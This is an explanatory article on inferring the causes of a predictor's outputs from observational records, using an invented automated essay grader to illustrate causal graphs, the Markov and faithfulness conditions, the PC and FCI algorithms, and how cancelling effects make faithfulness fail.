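# Inferring what causes a model's outputs from observational records: faithfulness and simplicity assumptions

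## Causal graphs and what observational records leave open

Causal discovery is the attempt to infer causes from data in which nobody intervened. It grew out of causal modelling, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces to the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers have since taken up causal modelling. More recently, researchers have applied causal discovery to machine learning, where they try to explain the output of a *predictor*, a trained system such as a classifier or an automated scorer. Their evidence is an *observational record*, a log of features and outputs that no experimenter set.

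Suppose a school used an automated essay grader for years and logged each essay's length L, its number of spelling errors E, and the grade Ŷ the program gave it. (The hat marks a predicted value, as opposed to the grade a teacher would have given.) The school no longer has the program or the essays, only the log. L and E are *recorded features*, meaning human-readable properties that are in the log. Long essays in the log have higher grades, and the school wants to know whether length raised them.

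### What it means for length to cause the grade

The encyclopedia defines intervening on a variable as setting its value by a process that overrides whatever normally determines it and leaves the rest of the system alone. "L causes Ŷ" then means that setting L in this way would change Ŷ or, where chance plays a part, the distribution of Ŷ. Correlation is weaker, requiring only that knowing an essay's length L helps in guessing its grade Ŷ, for whatever reason.

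An invented example shows how much the association between length and grade can differ from the effect of changing length. Suppose half of all essays are well argued. A well-argued essay is long with probability 0.8, and a badly argued one with probability 0.2. The grader gives a high grade to 90% of well-argued essays and 30% of the others, whatever their length. In the log, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of long essays have a high grade, compared with 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% of short ones. But if the essays were padded or cut without changing the argument, 60% would get a high grade at either length. Suppose instead that argument has no effect and length alone raises the chance of a high grade from 42% to 78%. Padding a short essay into a long one would then raise that chance by 36 percentage points. L and Ŷ would have the same joint distribution in both cases, so logging more essays would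 not help tell the cases apart.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels. The first is association, such as whether long essays get higher grades. The second is intervention, such as whether lengthening essays would raise grades. The third is counterfactual and concerns a single case, such as whether an essay that got a 3 would have got a 4 had it been longer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evidence from one level does not support claims on a higher one, and that interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, often write as though it did. In their running example, a researcher can decode refusal from a language model's internal activations if those activations predict that the model will refuse a request. But an earlier layer may encode some other concept that causes both the activations and the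 refusal, much as good argument caused both length and grade.

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often wording goes beyond method, comparing the levels of the two for 186 claims in 50 papers. The wording was at a higher level than the method in 53.5% of cases, or 47% when stock phrases such as "the circuit" were coded more leniently. Most of the papers used interventions, and only 36 claims rested on observation alone. However, 23 of those 36 had counterfactual wording, two levels above their evidence. These figures are rough, because language models did the coding with only moderate agreement, and people checked only part of it. The codebook also puts the verb "encodes" on the counterfactual level, although Joshi and colleagues concede that many researchers use it to mean only that something is decodable. They warn against treating the rate as a judgment on the findings themselves.

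*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which intervening on a model changed the answer that observation had suggested. The paper studies latent reasoning models, which carry out intermediate steps in hidden numerical states instead of written words. Earlier researchers had examined those states while a model followed links through a network. They found what resembled a search, with weight spread over several candidate nodes and then gathering on the right one, and they attributed it to the loop that feeds each hidden state into the next. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model on the same curriculum without the loop, and it showed the same pattern. They then removed the hidden steps altogether. The accuracy of one model, Coconut, fell from 98.0% to 97.8% on the network task and from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. Only this removal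 showed that the hidden steps mattered for arithmetic and hardly at all for the network task. The main experiments used a small model, GPT-2, and the numbers may not carry over to large ones.

### Why anyone works from records

Anyone who can run the predictor should run it, since a direct test answers the intervention question without most of the assumptions that a log requires. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, did so with a scorer built on large language models, which marks short written answers about workplace and study dilemmas from 1 to 5. They altered 545 answers and scored them again. Pasting a second copy of each answer after the first doubled the mean length, from 54 to 107 words, and lowered the mean score from 3.11 to 2.82. Adding a paraphrase of the question made the answers 77% longer and left the mean at 3.12. Misspelling had little effect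 until about 30% of characters were wrong. An older scorer had behaved quite differently: an earlier study that Walsh and Ivan cite found that the same doubling changed its grades by 0.93 on average, upwards, on a scale of 1 to 6. So the answer to "does length raise the grade?" depends on the grader, and experience with one is a poor guide to the next. (Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the scorer they tested, and the test was designed to disregard spelling.)

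Often nobody outside the vendor can run such a test. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, is proprietary, so researchers have had to study it from court records. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a regression to records from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that being African-American raises the score even with criminal history and sex held fixed. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, objected that the regression assumed a straight-line dependence on age. Working mostly from the same data, they estimated a curved dependence, subtracted it, and found that the score does not necessarily depend on race. Of the 137 questionnaire items COMPAS draws on, they had none of the 12 on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. Their reconstruction also assumes that the score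 is a sum of separate contributions, which they say only its designers could check. *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), another audit of COMPAS from records, also lists features missing from the data as a possible explanation of its findings.

Secrecy is one of several reasons an investigator may have to rely on observational records instead of experiments. A vendor may have retired a system, leaving only its old outputs. If the suspected cause is a property of the training data, the experiment requires retraining the predictor without that property, and few people can afford to retrain a large model even once.

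Some features cannot be edited without changing others. Doubling an essay makes it longer but also repetitive, so a lower grade may be a response to the repetition. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in reward models, which score a language model's replies as a stand-in for human judgement. The researchers added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening letter and nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which looks like an effect of the first letter, but the reward stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel. Comparing the first rewrite with the second therefore removes the bias, provided that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the edit and that their effect simply adds to the rest of the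 reward. Applied to leading reward models, this method gave a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short replies. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of such models may be mainly an artefact of the plain comparison, which is also the comparison a reader of the school's log would be likely to make.

The grader is a program that computes Ŷ from the text, so the tokens, the program and any randomness in it together determine the grade. But the log does not contain the tokens. It contains only L and E, two crude summaries of them, and omits vocabulary, structure, topic and everything else that the program may respond to. All these properties are correlated because of how people write, so a summary that has no effect on the grade can still be correlated with a property that does. Image classifiers pose the same problem with pixels in place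 of tokens, so Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, allow for unrecorded causes when they look for the readable features behind a classifier's output. The text exists before the grade, so Ŷ cannot be a cause of L or E.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph represents a hypothesis about causes as variables and arrows. An arrow from L to Ŷ means that L is a direct cause of Ŷ, so one could hold all the other variables in the graph fixed at some setting and still change Ŷ by changing L. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the log also included the number of distinct points an essay makes, the arrow from L to Ŷ might be replaced by a path through that number. The graphs here are *directed acyclic graphs*, or DAGs, in which no sequence of arrows leads from a variable back to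 itself.

Three variables and two arrows can form three basic shapes. In a *chain*, E → L → Ŷ, pupils who struggle with spelling write less, and shorter essays get lower grades. In a *fork*, E ← L → Ŷ, longer essays offer more chances to misspell and also get higher grades, but the errors themselves don't affect the grade. In both shapes, E and Ŷ correlate across the whole log but not among essays of equal length. E and Ŷ are then *conditionally independent* given L, meaning that the error count doesn't help predict the grade once the length is known.

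In a *collider*, L → Ŷ ← E, looking only at cases with one value of the common effect can instead create a correlation between its causes. Suppose half the essays are long, half are free of errors, and length and spelling are unrelated. The grader passes any essay that is long or free of errors. Among the essays that passed, half of the long ones are free of errors and all of the short ones are. A school that kept only these essays would find worse spelling in the long ones, and might wrongly conclude that length and spelling are related across all essays.

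The rule of *d-separation* extends these three cases to graphs of any size. In the definition that Lam (2023), in *Causal Razors*, gives, a path between two variables is open, given a set of known variables, if two things hold:

- no variable on the path is in the known set, except where two arrows on the path meet head to head;
- every variable where two arrows do meet head to head is in the known set or has a descendant (a variable further down the arrows) in it.

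A set of variables d-separates two others if conditioning on the set leaves no path between them open. Conditioning on L closes the only path from E to Ŷ in both the chain and the fork. In the collider, the path from L to E is closed until we condition on Ŷ.

D-separation is a property of the graph alone, and the *causal Markov condition* connects it to data. Under this condition, every independence that the true causal graph implies by d-separation holds in the distribution. For the fork, this requires only that E and Ŷ be independent given L. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* derives an equivalent form, in which the joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. The fork gives P(L) · P(E | L) · P(Ŷ | L), and the chain gives P(E) · P(L | E) · P(Ŷ | L).

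These two products describe the same distributions, because P(L) · P(E | L) and P(E) · P(L | E) both equal P(L, E). No log could therefore distinguish the fork from the chain by its independences. Graphs that imply exactly the same independences are *Markov equivalent* and form a *Markov equivalence class*. By a theorem of Verma and Pearl, two DAGs are equivalent if and only if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders among those whose two causes are not joined to each other. The reversed chain E ← L ← Ŷ is thus in the same class as the fork and the chain, although the time order excludes it. E → L ← Ŷ joins the same pairs but is in a class of its own because it has a collider at L. The fork and the chain still imply different effects of an intervention. Giving pupils a spell-checker while they write would raise grades if the chain is right, because they would write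 more, but would not affect grades if the fork is right.

### What the Markov condition leaves open

The Markov condition rules out graphs that imply an independence the data contradict. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independence, so it always satisfies the condition, as Lam notes. Lam also notes that adding arrows to any graph that satisfies the condition produces another graph that satisfies it.

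There are 25 DAGs on three variables, and in 12 of them no arrow leaves Ŷ. If the school finds exactly one independence in its log, that E and Ŷ are independent given L, then four of the 12 remain possible.

| Surviving graph | Is E a cause of the grade? |
|---|---|
| E ← L → Ŷ | No |
| E → L → Ŷ | Yes, through length |
| E ← L → Ŷ, with E → Ŷ added | Yes, directly |
| E → L → Ŷ, with E → Ŷ added | Yes, directly and through length |

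All four graphs contain L → Ŷ. With the time order known and no common cause missing, a graph without that arrow would imply that L and Ŷ are independent given E, but in the log they are dependent. The Markov condition can therefore establish an arrow when a dependence persists, but it cannot remove one. The two graphs that join every pair include an arrow from E to Ŷ, even though spelling makes no difference to the chance of any grade once length is fixed. Few would object to removing the arrow for that reason, but doing so requires an assumption beyond the Markov condition.

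These conclusions assume that the log omits no common cause, which is hard to believe for an essay grader. A *hidden common cause* is an unrecorded variable that influences two recorded ones, such as quality of argument in the invented numbers above. If the school admits that possibility, it can no longer infer the arrow from L to Ŷ, because quality of argument could produce the whole dependence. Nor can it rule out an arrow from E to Ŷ. Ambitious writers may use harder words, misspell more of them, and gain marks for vocabulary, which the log does not record. If the grader also deducts marks for errors, the gain and loss can cancel, and E and Ŷ will look independent among essays of equal length even though every error lowers the mark.

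Ruling out such coincidences requires a stronger assumption. One is *faithfulness*, the assumption that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the true causal graph and none results from effects cancelling out. Another is *frugality*, a preference for the graph with the fewest arrows. Faithfulness in this sense is unrelated to the "faithful explanations" of interpretability research. When Aswal and colleagues mention concerns about the faithfulness of chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer, the worry is that the written steps may not reflect how the model reached the answer. The causal assumption concerns a graph and a probability distribution, so it can hold or fail even for a grader that never explains anything.

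## The faithfulness condition and the PC and FCI algorithms

Faithfulness allows an investigator to infer something about the causal graph from an independence in the data. It holds if, whenever two sets of variables A and B are independent given a third set C, C d-separates A from B in the true graph. The causal Markov condition is the same implication in the opposite direction. Under both conditions, the distribution has exactly the independences that the graph implies:

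A ⊥ B | C in the distribution ⟺ C d-separates A from B in the graph

The school's log showed only one independence, between spelling errors E and grade Ŷ given length L, and the Markov condition left four possible graphs. Two of them have an arrow from E to Ŷ and imply no independence, so faithfulness excludes them. The fork E ← L → Ŷ and the chain E → L → Ŷ remain. If no common cause is missing from the log, the school can conclude that spelling has no direct effect on the grade. It still can't tell whether weak spellers get lower grades because they write less.

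### Adjacency and orientation

Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2012), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, separate out the two parts of the condition that search algorithms use.

- *Adjacency faithfulness*: if an arrow joins X and Y, in either direction, then X and Y are dependent whatever other variables we condition on.
- *Orientation faithfulness*: suppose arrows join X to Y and Y to Z, but no arrow joins X to Z. If both arrows point at Y, then X and Z are dependent given any set that includes Y. If not, X and Z are dependent given any set that leaves Y out.

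Adjacency faithfulness justifies deleting edges. If no arrow joins two variables in a DAG, some set of the other variables d-separates them, and by the Markov condition they are independent given that set. Adjacency faithfulness adds that two variables joined by an arrow are dependent given every set of the others. An algorithm can therefore search for a set that makes an edge's two ends independent, and keep the edge only if it finds none.

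Orientation faithfulness justifies the first arrowheads. Once the search has found a set that makes X and Z independent, Y is a collider if and only if that set leaves Y out.

Faithfulness can fail even when both parts of the condition hold. *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* (2023) describes such a case, although the violations that researchers usually discuss break one part or the other.

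### The PC algorithm

Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published the PC algorithm, which carries their initials, in 1991. It assumes that no common cause is missing from the record, and it has four steps:

1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Test each joined pair for independence, conditioning first on nothing, then on one other variable, then on two, and so on. At the first independence, delete the edge and record the conditioning set.
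3. For each X – Y – Z in which no edge joins X and Z, make Y a collider, X → Y ← Z, if the set recorded for X and Z leaves Y out.
4. Direct any remaining edge for which the other direction would create a cycle or a collider that step 3 did not find.

Step 2 takes its conditioning variables only from the current neighbours of the pair. This is safe because, if two variables are not joined, the direct causes of one of them always d-separate the pair, and those causes are among its neighbours. The restriction also avoids a large number of tests, especially those that condition on many variables and so have little power to detect a dependence.

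To see the algorithm at work, suppose the school's log has two more columns. T is the time allowed, which was longer in some classes because of the timetable. K is whether the pupil typed the essay or wrote it by hand for someone to transcribe. Leave spelling aside, and suppose that T, K, L and Ŷ have these independences between pairs and no others:

- T ⊥ K;
- T ⊥ Ŷ given L, and given L and K together;
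- K ⊥ Ŷ given L, and given L and T together.

PC starts with six edges. It deletes T – K without conditioning on anything and records the empty set for that pair. It then deletes T – Ŷ and K – Ŷ when conditioning on L, and records {L} for each. Larger conditioning sets yield no further deletions, so three edges remain, all meeting at L. The set recorded for T and K does not include L, so PC directs their edges as T → L ← K. The set recorded for T and Ŷ includes L, so L is not a collider between them. Since the edge from T already points into L, PC directs the last edge as L → Ŷ.

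PC has now directed every edge without being given the fact that the essay came before the grade. On the original three columns, with E ⊥ Ŷ given L, it would have returned E – L – Ŷ with no arrows. It can direct the edges here because T and K form a collider at L. Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2012) show in *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* that no other DAG among the 543 on four variables implies the same independences as this graph.

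In practice the school would have only estimates of these independences. Mani and colleagues point out that the output depends on the significance level of the tests, and that a single test can remove an edge even if the rest of the graph then fits badly.

PC can also orient edges wrongly when every independence test is correct. Suppose extra time turns medium essays into long ones but has no effect on short ones, and the grader penalises only short essays. Time (T) affects length (L) and length affects the grade (Ŷ), but T and Ŷ are independent, both overall and among essays of equal length. If the log held only these three variables, PC would delete T – Ŷ at the first test, record the empty set as the separating set, and therefore wrongly orient the remaining edges as T → L ← Ŷ. The error occurs because orientation faithfulness fails here, even though adjacency faithfulness holds.

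Ramsey and colleagues noticed that, if adjacency faithfulness holds, the data reveal this failure, because T and Ŷ are independent given one set that includes L and given another that doesn't. Their Conservative PC algorithm looks for such conflicts and marks the three variables as ambiguous instead of choosing an orientation. In their simulations it ran almost as fast as PC and produced significantly fewer false arrowheads, even when the data came from faithful models. However, Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, say that faithfulness as a whole is untestable without prior knowledge of the graph.

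### What a hidden common cause does to the search

A column for time allowed also separates the two graders from the previous section that no log of L and Ŷ could tell apart, one responding only to length and the other only to the quality of the argument. Suppose half the pupils have extra time, whatever the quality of their argument. Extra time raises the chance of a long essay from 70% to 90% for pupils who argue well, and from 10% to 30% for the others. The two graders then give these shares of high grades:

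| Essays | Time allowed | Grader responds to length | Grader responds to argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Extra | 63.6% | 60% |
| All | Standard | 56.4% | 60% |
| Long | Extra | 78% | 75% |
| Long | Standard | 78% | 82.5% |
| Short | Extra | 42% | 37.5% |
| Short | Standard | 42% | 45% |

If length raises the grade, T and Ŷ are dependent across the log and independent among essays of equal length. If the quality of the argument affects both length and grade instead, T and Ŷ are independent across the log and dependent among essays of equal length, because conditioning on L opens the path T → L ← argument → Ŷ. For example, among long essays, those written in standard time are more often well argued, because something other than extra time must explain their length.

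PC returns the wrong graph for the argument-driven grader. Suppose that typing, like extra time, affects only length. T, K and Ŷ are then unconditionally independent of one another, so PC deletes the same three edges as before but records the empty set for each. This makes L a collider for every pair, and PC returns T → L, K → L and Ŷ → L. In this graph, the grade causes the essay's length. A DAG on these four variables cannot represent a common cause outside them, so PC uses the only arrow that fits the independences.

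### FCI and its edge marks

FCI (fast causal inference) is the version of the search that allows for hidden common causes. Like PC, it starts with every pair of variables joined and deletes the edge between two variables if they are independent given some set of the others. With hidden common causes, however, this separating set can include variables that are neighbours of neither. FCI therefore orients colliders provisionally, uses them to find more candidate sets, and tests again. It then orients the colliders again on the remaining edges and applies a longer list of orientation rules than PC does.

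The result is a *partial ancestral graph*, or PAG. It represents every DAG, with any number of hidden variables, that implies the same independences among the recorded ones. Each end of each edge has one of three marks. In the definition that Mani and colleagues give, an arrowhead at B on an edge between A and B means that B is not a cause of A in any of those DAGs. A tail at A means that A is a cause of B in all of them, directly or through other variables. A circle means that the DAGs disagree. Sani and colleagues explain the resulting edges for the case where one end is a predictor's output:

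| Edge | What it means |
|---|---|
| L → Ŷ | Length is a cause of the grade. |
| L ↔ Ŷ | Length is not a cause of the grade; a hidden common cause links them. |
| L o→ Ŷ | Length is a cause of the grade, or a hidden common cause links them, or both. |
| No edge | Length and grade are independent given some set of recorded variables. |

An edge with circles at both ends, L o–o Ŷ, leaves open even whether Ŷ causes L.

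The original FCI rules find every arrowhead that the independences determine, but not every tail, according to *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012). Zhang later added six rules that find the remaining tails. Three of them matter only under *selection bias*, which occurs when a case's chance of entering the log depends on the values of its variables.

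### The pattern that certifies a cause

Finding a tail at the feature's end is the hard part. A collider alone doesn't establish one, because T → L ← K has the same independences as a graph in which one hidden variable affects T and L and another affects K and L. The collider supports only the conclusion that L causes neither T nor K, which Mani and colleagues call an "acausal discovery".

A fourth variable changes this. The independences given to PC match what Mani and colleagues call a *Y structure*, after its shape. Two independent variables, T and K, point into L, L points to Ŷ, and Ŷ is independent of T and K given L. They show that under the Markov and faithfulness conditions, this pattern guarantees that L causes Ŷ and that the two have no hidden common cause.

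The proof uses steps already on the table. T and K are independent but become dependent given L, so the edges from T and K have arrowheads at L. T and Ŷ are independent given L, so L is not a collider between T and Ŷ. With an arrowhead at L on the edge from T, the edge to Ŷ must have a tail there, and FCI writes L → Ŷ. A hidden common cause of L and Ŷ would have made T and Ŷ dependent among essays of equal length, as happened with the argument-driven grader. (Some arrows in larger PAGs establish a cause and still leave a hidden common cause possible. The arrow in a Y structure excludes it.)

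The certificate covers only the arrow from L to Ŷ. The edges from T and K remain o→, so T and L may be associated only because classes with longer lessons have more fluent writers. The conclusion about length and grade would still hold in that case. But if extra time also improved vocabulary and the grader rewarded vocabulary, T and Ŷ would ordinarily remain dependent given L. The pattern would then be absent, and FCI would not issue the certificate. The school needs two influences on length that affect the grade only through length, and few logs of real essays are likely to contain them.

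The argument uses K only to show that L does not cause T. The school already knows this because the timetable came before the essays, so T would be enough without K if the log held every essay. If the log is selective, T might not be enough. Suppose argument drives the grade, extra time has no effect on length, and the school kept an essay only if it was long or written in extra time. In the log, T and Ŷ would be dependent overall but independent among essays of equal length, as they would be if length raised the grade.

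The full Y structure is safer. Earlier proofs of its guarantee assumed there was no selection bias, but *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) shows that it holds even when selection bias is possible. For instance, if the school kept only passing essays, T and K would ordinarily become dependent, so the pattern would not appear.

### The fact that the output causes no feature

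Sani and colleagues give FCI one piece of background knowledge, that Ŷ does not cause any recorded feature. FCI therefore puts an arrowhead at Ŷ on every edge that reaches it. How much this helps depends on which edge orientations the independences have already determined.

On the original log of L, E and Ŷ, FCI alone returns E o–o L o–o Ŷ. The background fact turns the second edge into L o→ Ŷ. This rules out the grade causing the length, which nobody at the school believed, but leaves open whether length or argument drives the grade. With a Y structure, FCI already returns the arrow, so the background fact adds nothing.

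The background fact adds more information for the argument-driven grader when T and K are in the log. FCI alone puts an arrowhead at L on the edge between L and Ŷ, which means that length is not a cause of the grade. The background fact puts an arrowhead at Ŷ, so the edge becomes L ↔ Ŷ. FCI has then inferred a hidden common cause, even though the log contains no measure of argument. PC, given the same independences, oriented the edge from the grade to length.

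Sani and colleagues also allow for knowledge about the features, for example that none of them causes another. On the original log, this assumption would turn the edge between E and L into E ↔ L, and because L is not a collider between E and Ŷ, FCI would conclude L → Ŷ. The assumption is false for essays, since a longer text has more room for errors, but it is easier to defend for annotated images, in which wing colour does not cause beak shape.

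### The measure-zero argument

All these conclusions depend on faithfulness, and the usual defence of it is that violations are infinitely unlikely. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines gave the argument for linear models with normally distributed errors in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. Meek (2013), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, a paper that first appeared in 1995, extended it to variables with finitely many values. For a fixed graph it runs as follows:

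1. An independence that the graph does not imply holds only if the model's parameters satisfy a certain polynomial equation, and some parameter values do not satisfy it.
2. The solutions of such an equation have zero volume (Lebesgue measure zero) in the space of all parameter values.
3. A finite set of variables has only finitely many possible independences, so the unfaithful parameter values together still have zero volume.
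4. The world sets the parameters as if by a draw from a smooth distribution, one that gives zero probability to any region of zero volume.
5. The probability of an unfaithful distribution is therefore zero.

The chain T → L → Ŷ from the length-driven grader is a small enough case to work by hand. Let p₁ and p₀ be the chances of a long essay with and without extra time, and q₁ and q₀ the chances of a high grade for long and short essays. Extra time then changes the chance of a high grade by

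(p₁ − p₀)(q₁ − q₀) = (0.6 − 0.4)(0.78 − 0.42) = 0.072,

which is the gap between 63.6% and 56.4% in the table. T and Ŷ are independent only if this product is zero, so only if p₁ = p₀ or q₁ = q₀. The four chances range over a four-dimensional cube, and each equation picks out a three-dimensional slice of it, which has no volume. Larger graphs have longer polynomials, some of which reach zero because the effects along separate paths cancel, but the reasoning is the same.

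The claims about polynomials and volume are theorems for these families of models, but the argument depends mainly on a claim about how the world sets parameters, which is not a theorem. Boeken and colleagues note that whether a set has measure zero depends on the chosen measure. A process that steers parameters towards a balance does not resemble a draw from a smooth distribution. Training a predictor may not resemble one either, because it adjusts many parameters together to meet one objective.

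The argument also depends on fixing the graph first. If the graph has an arrow between every pair of L, E and Ŷ, the effect of E on Ŷ is one of its parameters. The value zero has no volume either, so by the same reasoning spelling would almost certainly have some direct effect, however small. Inferring a missing arrow from an independence therefore requires giving the graph without the arrow a positive probability of its own. An exact independence then favours that graph, because the denser one produces it with probability zero. Assigning that probability may be reasonable for a program, which can lack any step that responds to spelling. It is less obviously reasonable for a large neural network, in which almost every property of the text may have some slight influence.

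Boeken and colleagues avoid choosing a measure in their most general results. They show that, among all distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for a given graph, the faithful ones form an open and dense set. This means that any small enough change to a faithful distribution leaves it faithful, and that faithful distributions lie arbitrarily close to every unfaithful one. Similar results hold when some variables are hidden. Under regularity conditions and with a suitable independence test, PC and FCI converge on the right answer as the log grows, for an open and dense set of models. However, these results can't replace the premise about smooth draws, because an open and dense set need not have high probability. Boeken and colleagues mention an open and dense subset of the interval from 0 to 1 that has a total length of only one half.

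Meek was cautious about what the theorem means for learning from data. It concerns exact independences in a whole population, but an investigator has only a finite log and tests that can miss a weak dependence. Meek suggested that the interesting problems would come from near violations of faithfulness, and the set of distributions close to a violation does have positive volume.

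## How faithfulness fails

Faithfulness fails most simply when a feature affects the grade along two paths and the effects cancel. Suppose the school rescales length L and spelling errors E so that each has variance 1, and treats the grade Ŷ as a continuous number. Unknown to the school, the log arose from these two equations:

E = 0.8L + noise of variance 0.36

Ŷ = 0.4L − 0.5E + noise of variance 0.16

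Essay length L and both noise terms are normally distributed and independent. Longer essays contain more errors, the grader rewards length and penalises errors, and the log includes every common cause. The variance of the grade Ŷ is 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5. An increase of one standard deviation in spelling errors therefore lowers the grade by one standard deviation.

The covariance of L and Ŷ is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0, so their correlation is exactly 0. E and Ŷ have a covariance of 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.18 and a correlation of −0.36. The *partial correlation* of L and Ŷ given E, which is their correlation among essays with equally many errors, is

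[0 − 0.8 × (−0.36)] / √[(1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.36²)] = 0.288 / 0.560 ≈ 0.51.

FCI, with the background fact that Ŷ causes no feature, handles this log as follows:

1. It finds L and Ŷ independent without conditioning on anything, deletes the edge between them and records the empty set.
2. It keeps L – E and E – Ŷ, because both pairs are dependent with or without the remaining variable.
3. The recorded set leaves out E, so FCI makes E a collider: L o→ E ←o Ŷ.
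4. The background fact adds an arrowhead at Ŷ, which gives L o→ E ↔ Ŷ.

In this graph, neither length nor spelling causes the grade, and errors and grades share a hidden common cause. In the true graph, both features directly cause the grade and there is no hidden common cause.

The conclusion about spelling is wrong, since correcting errors would raise grades. The conclusion about length is partly defensible, since grades would not change if pupils wrote more and made errors at their usual rate. But if someone proofread the extra text so that the error count stayed the same, an extra standard deviation of length would add 0.4 to the grade.

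### Near-cancellation and the size of the log

An exact zero is not necessary for this mistake, because a test on a finite log can miss a weak dependence. If the penalty on errors is 0.45 instead of 0.5, the correlation of L and Ŷ is 0.04 / 0.484 ≈ 0.083. A standard approximation for the number of records that gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation ρ at the 5% level is

n ≈ 3 + (2.80 / artanh ρ)²,

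which comes to about 1,150 essays here. The table applies the formula to other penalties.

| Effect of errors on the grade | Correlation of length and grade | Essays needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.34 | 65 |
| −0.40 | 0.17 | 270 |
| −0.45 | 0.083 | 1,150 |
| −0.49 | 0.016 | 30,000 |
| −0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

With a penalty of 0.45 and a log of 200 essays, the test would miss the dependence about four times in five, and FCI would usually return the same wrong graph as before. Yet the partial correlation given E is still 0.51, which about 30 essays would be enough to detect. The search does not use this evidence because it runs the unconditional test first and deletes the edge as soon as one test finds independence.

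If the log were much larger and the tests detected every dependence, FCI would keep all three edges and return L o→ Ŷ and E o→ Ŷ. The school would no longer wrongly exclude length and spelling, but it still could not conclude that either affects the grade.

Meek expected such near violations to cause trouble. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) measured how common they are in linear models with normal noise. They used *λ-strong-faithfulness*, which requires every partial correlation that the graph does not force to zero to exceed a threshold λ in absolute value. For each setting, they generated 10,000 random graphs with effects drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 and counted how many violated the condition. The next table gives their results for sparse graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours per variable. The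 last column uses the formula above.

| Threshold λ | Share of models that break the condition | Records needed to detect a correlation of size λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all | 780 |
| 0.01 | about 90% | 78,500 |
| 0.001 | about 70% | 7.8 million |

These shares overstate the risk to any single edge. Ten variables have 11,520 partial correlations (45 pairs with 256 possible conditioning sets each), and one small value among them breaks the condition. However, the shares fell only slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted just the pairs joined by an arrow and the smaller conditioning sets that PC needs. The shares also depend on drawing the effects evenly, and would be higher if more of the effects were weak.

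The shape of the graph also affects how likely violations are. In a tree, only one path connects any two variables, so no effects can cancel and strong effects mostly prevent violations. Strong effects gave hardly any protection in graphs where one variable affects many others and all of those affect a final one. An essay grader might well have this shape, if a pupil's ability influences eight features and each of them influences the grade. Uhler and colleagues proved that, for a graph of this kind with ten variables, at least 64% of the parameter space lies within 0.001 of a violation.

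Robins, Scheines and colleagues showed in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (2003) that no sample size removes the problem of cancelling effects. In one of their examples, smoking X raises a measure of disease Y by 0.72, while an unrecorded common cause Z affects X by 0.9 and Y by −0.8. Because 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, smoking and disease are uncorrelated despite the large effect. If only X and Y are recorded, assuming faithfulness implies that smoking does not cause the disease when the two are independent, but allows no conclusion when they are dependent. The first conclusion is the only definite one, and a cancellation like this can make it false.

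Faithfulness excludes exact cancellation but allows models that come arbitrarily close to it. For any one faithful model, the chance of error goes to zero as the log grows, a property called *pointwise consistency*. *Uniform consistency* requires a sample size at which the chance of error is small for every faithful model at once. Robins and colleagues proved that no test has this property when hidden common causes are possible, even if the investigator knows the time order. For every sample size, there are two faithful models with different causal effects that a sample of that size cannot distinguish, so no log, however large, has a guaranteed error rate. The table of penalties illustrates the problem, since a penalty of 0.499 would raise the number of essays required from 30,000 to about three million.

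The proof does not depend on the kind of test, so it also covers Bayesian tests and methods that score whole graphs. Traditional score-based methods typically rely on faithfulness anyway, according to *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025). Robins and colleagues call the implications for observational research controversial. They also point out that researchers who drop variables with small regression coefficients from a causal study already make the same assumption without stating it.

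The problem gets worse as the record omits more variables. *An empirical study of one of the simplest causal prediction algorithms* tested a method that looks for a four-variable pattern of independences, much like the Y structure, and uses it to predict the effect of an intervention. The method worked well when few variables were unrecorded, but when many were, its predictions could be less accurate than those of simple baselines that would not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data. According to the paper, violations of strong faithfulness become more likely as the number of unrecorded variables grows. The school's log records only two features, so it omits many variables.

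### Causes that act only in combination

Two features can also each look irrelevant because the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose each essay uses British or American spelling, and the grader uses a British or American dictionary, depending on which of the school's computers someone used. The grader gives a high grade to 90% of essays whose spelling matches the dictionary and to 30% of the others. If half the essays with each spelling are graded with each dictionary, then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of British-spelled essays get a high grade, and so do 60% of American-spelled ones. If the essays are also split evenly between the two spellings, 60% get a high grade with either dictionary.

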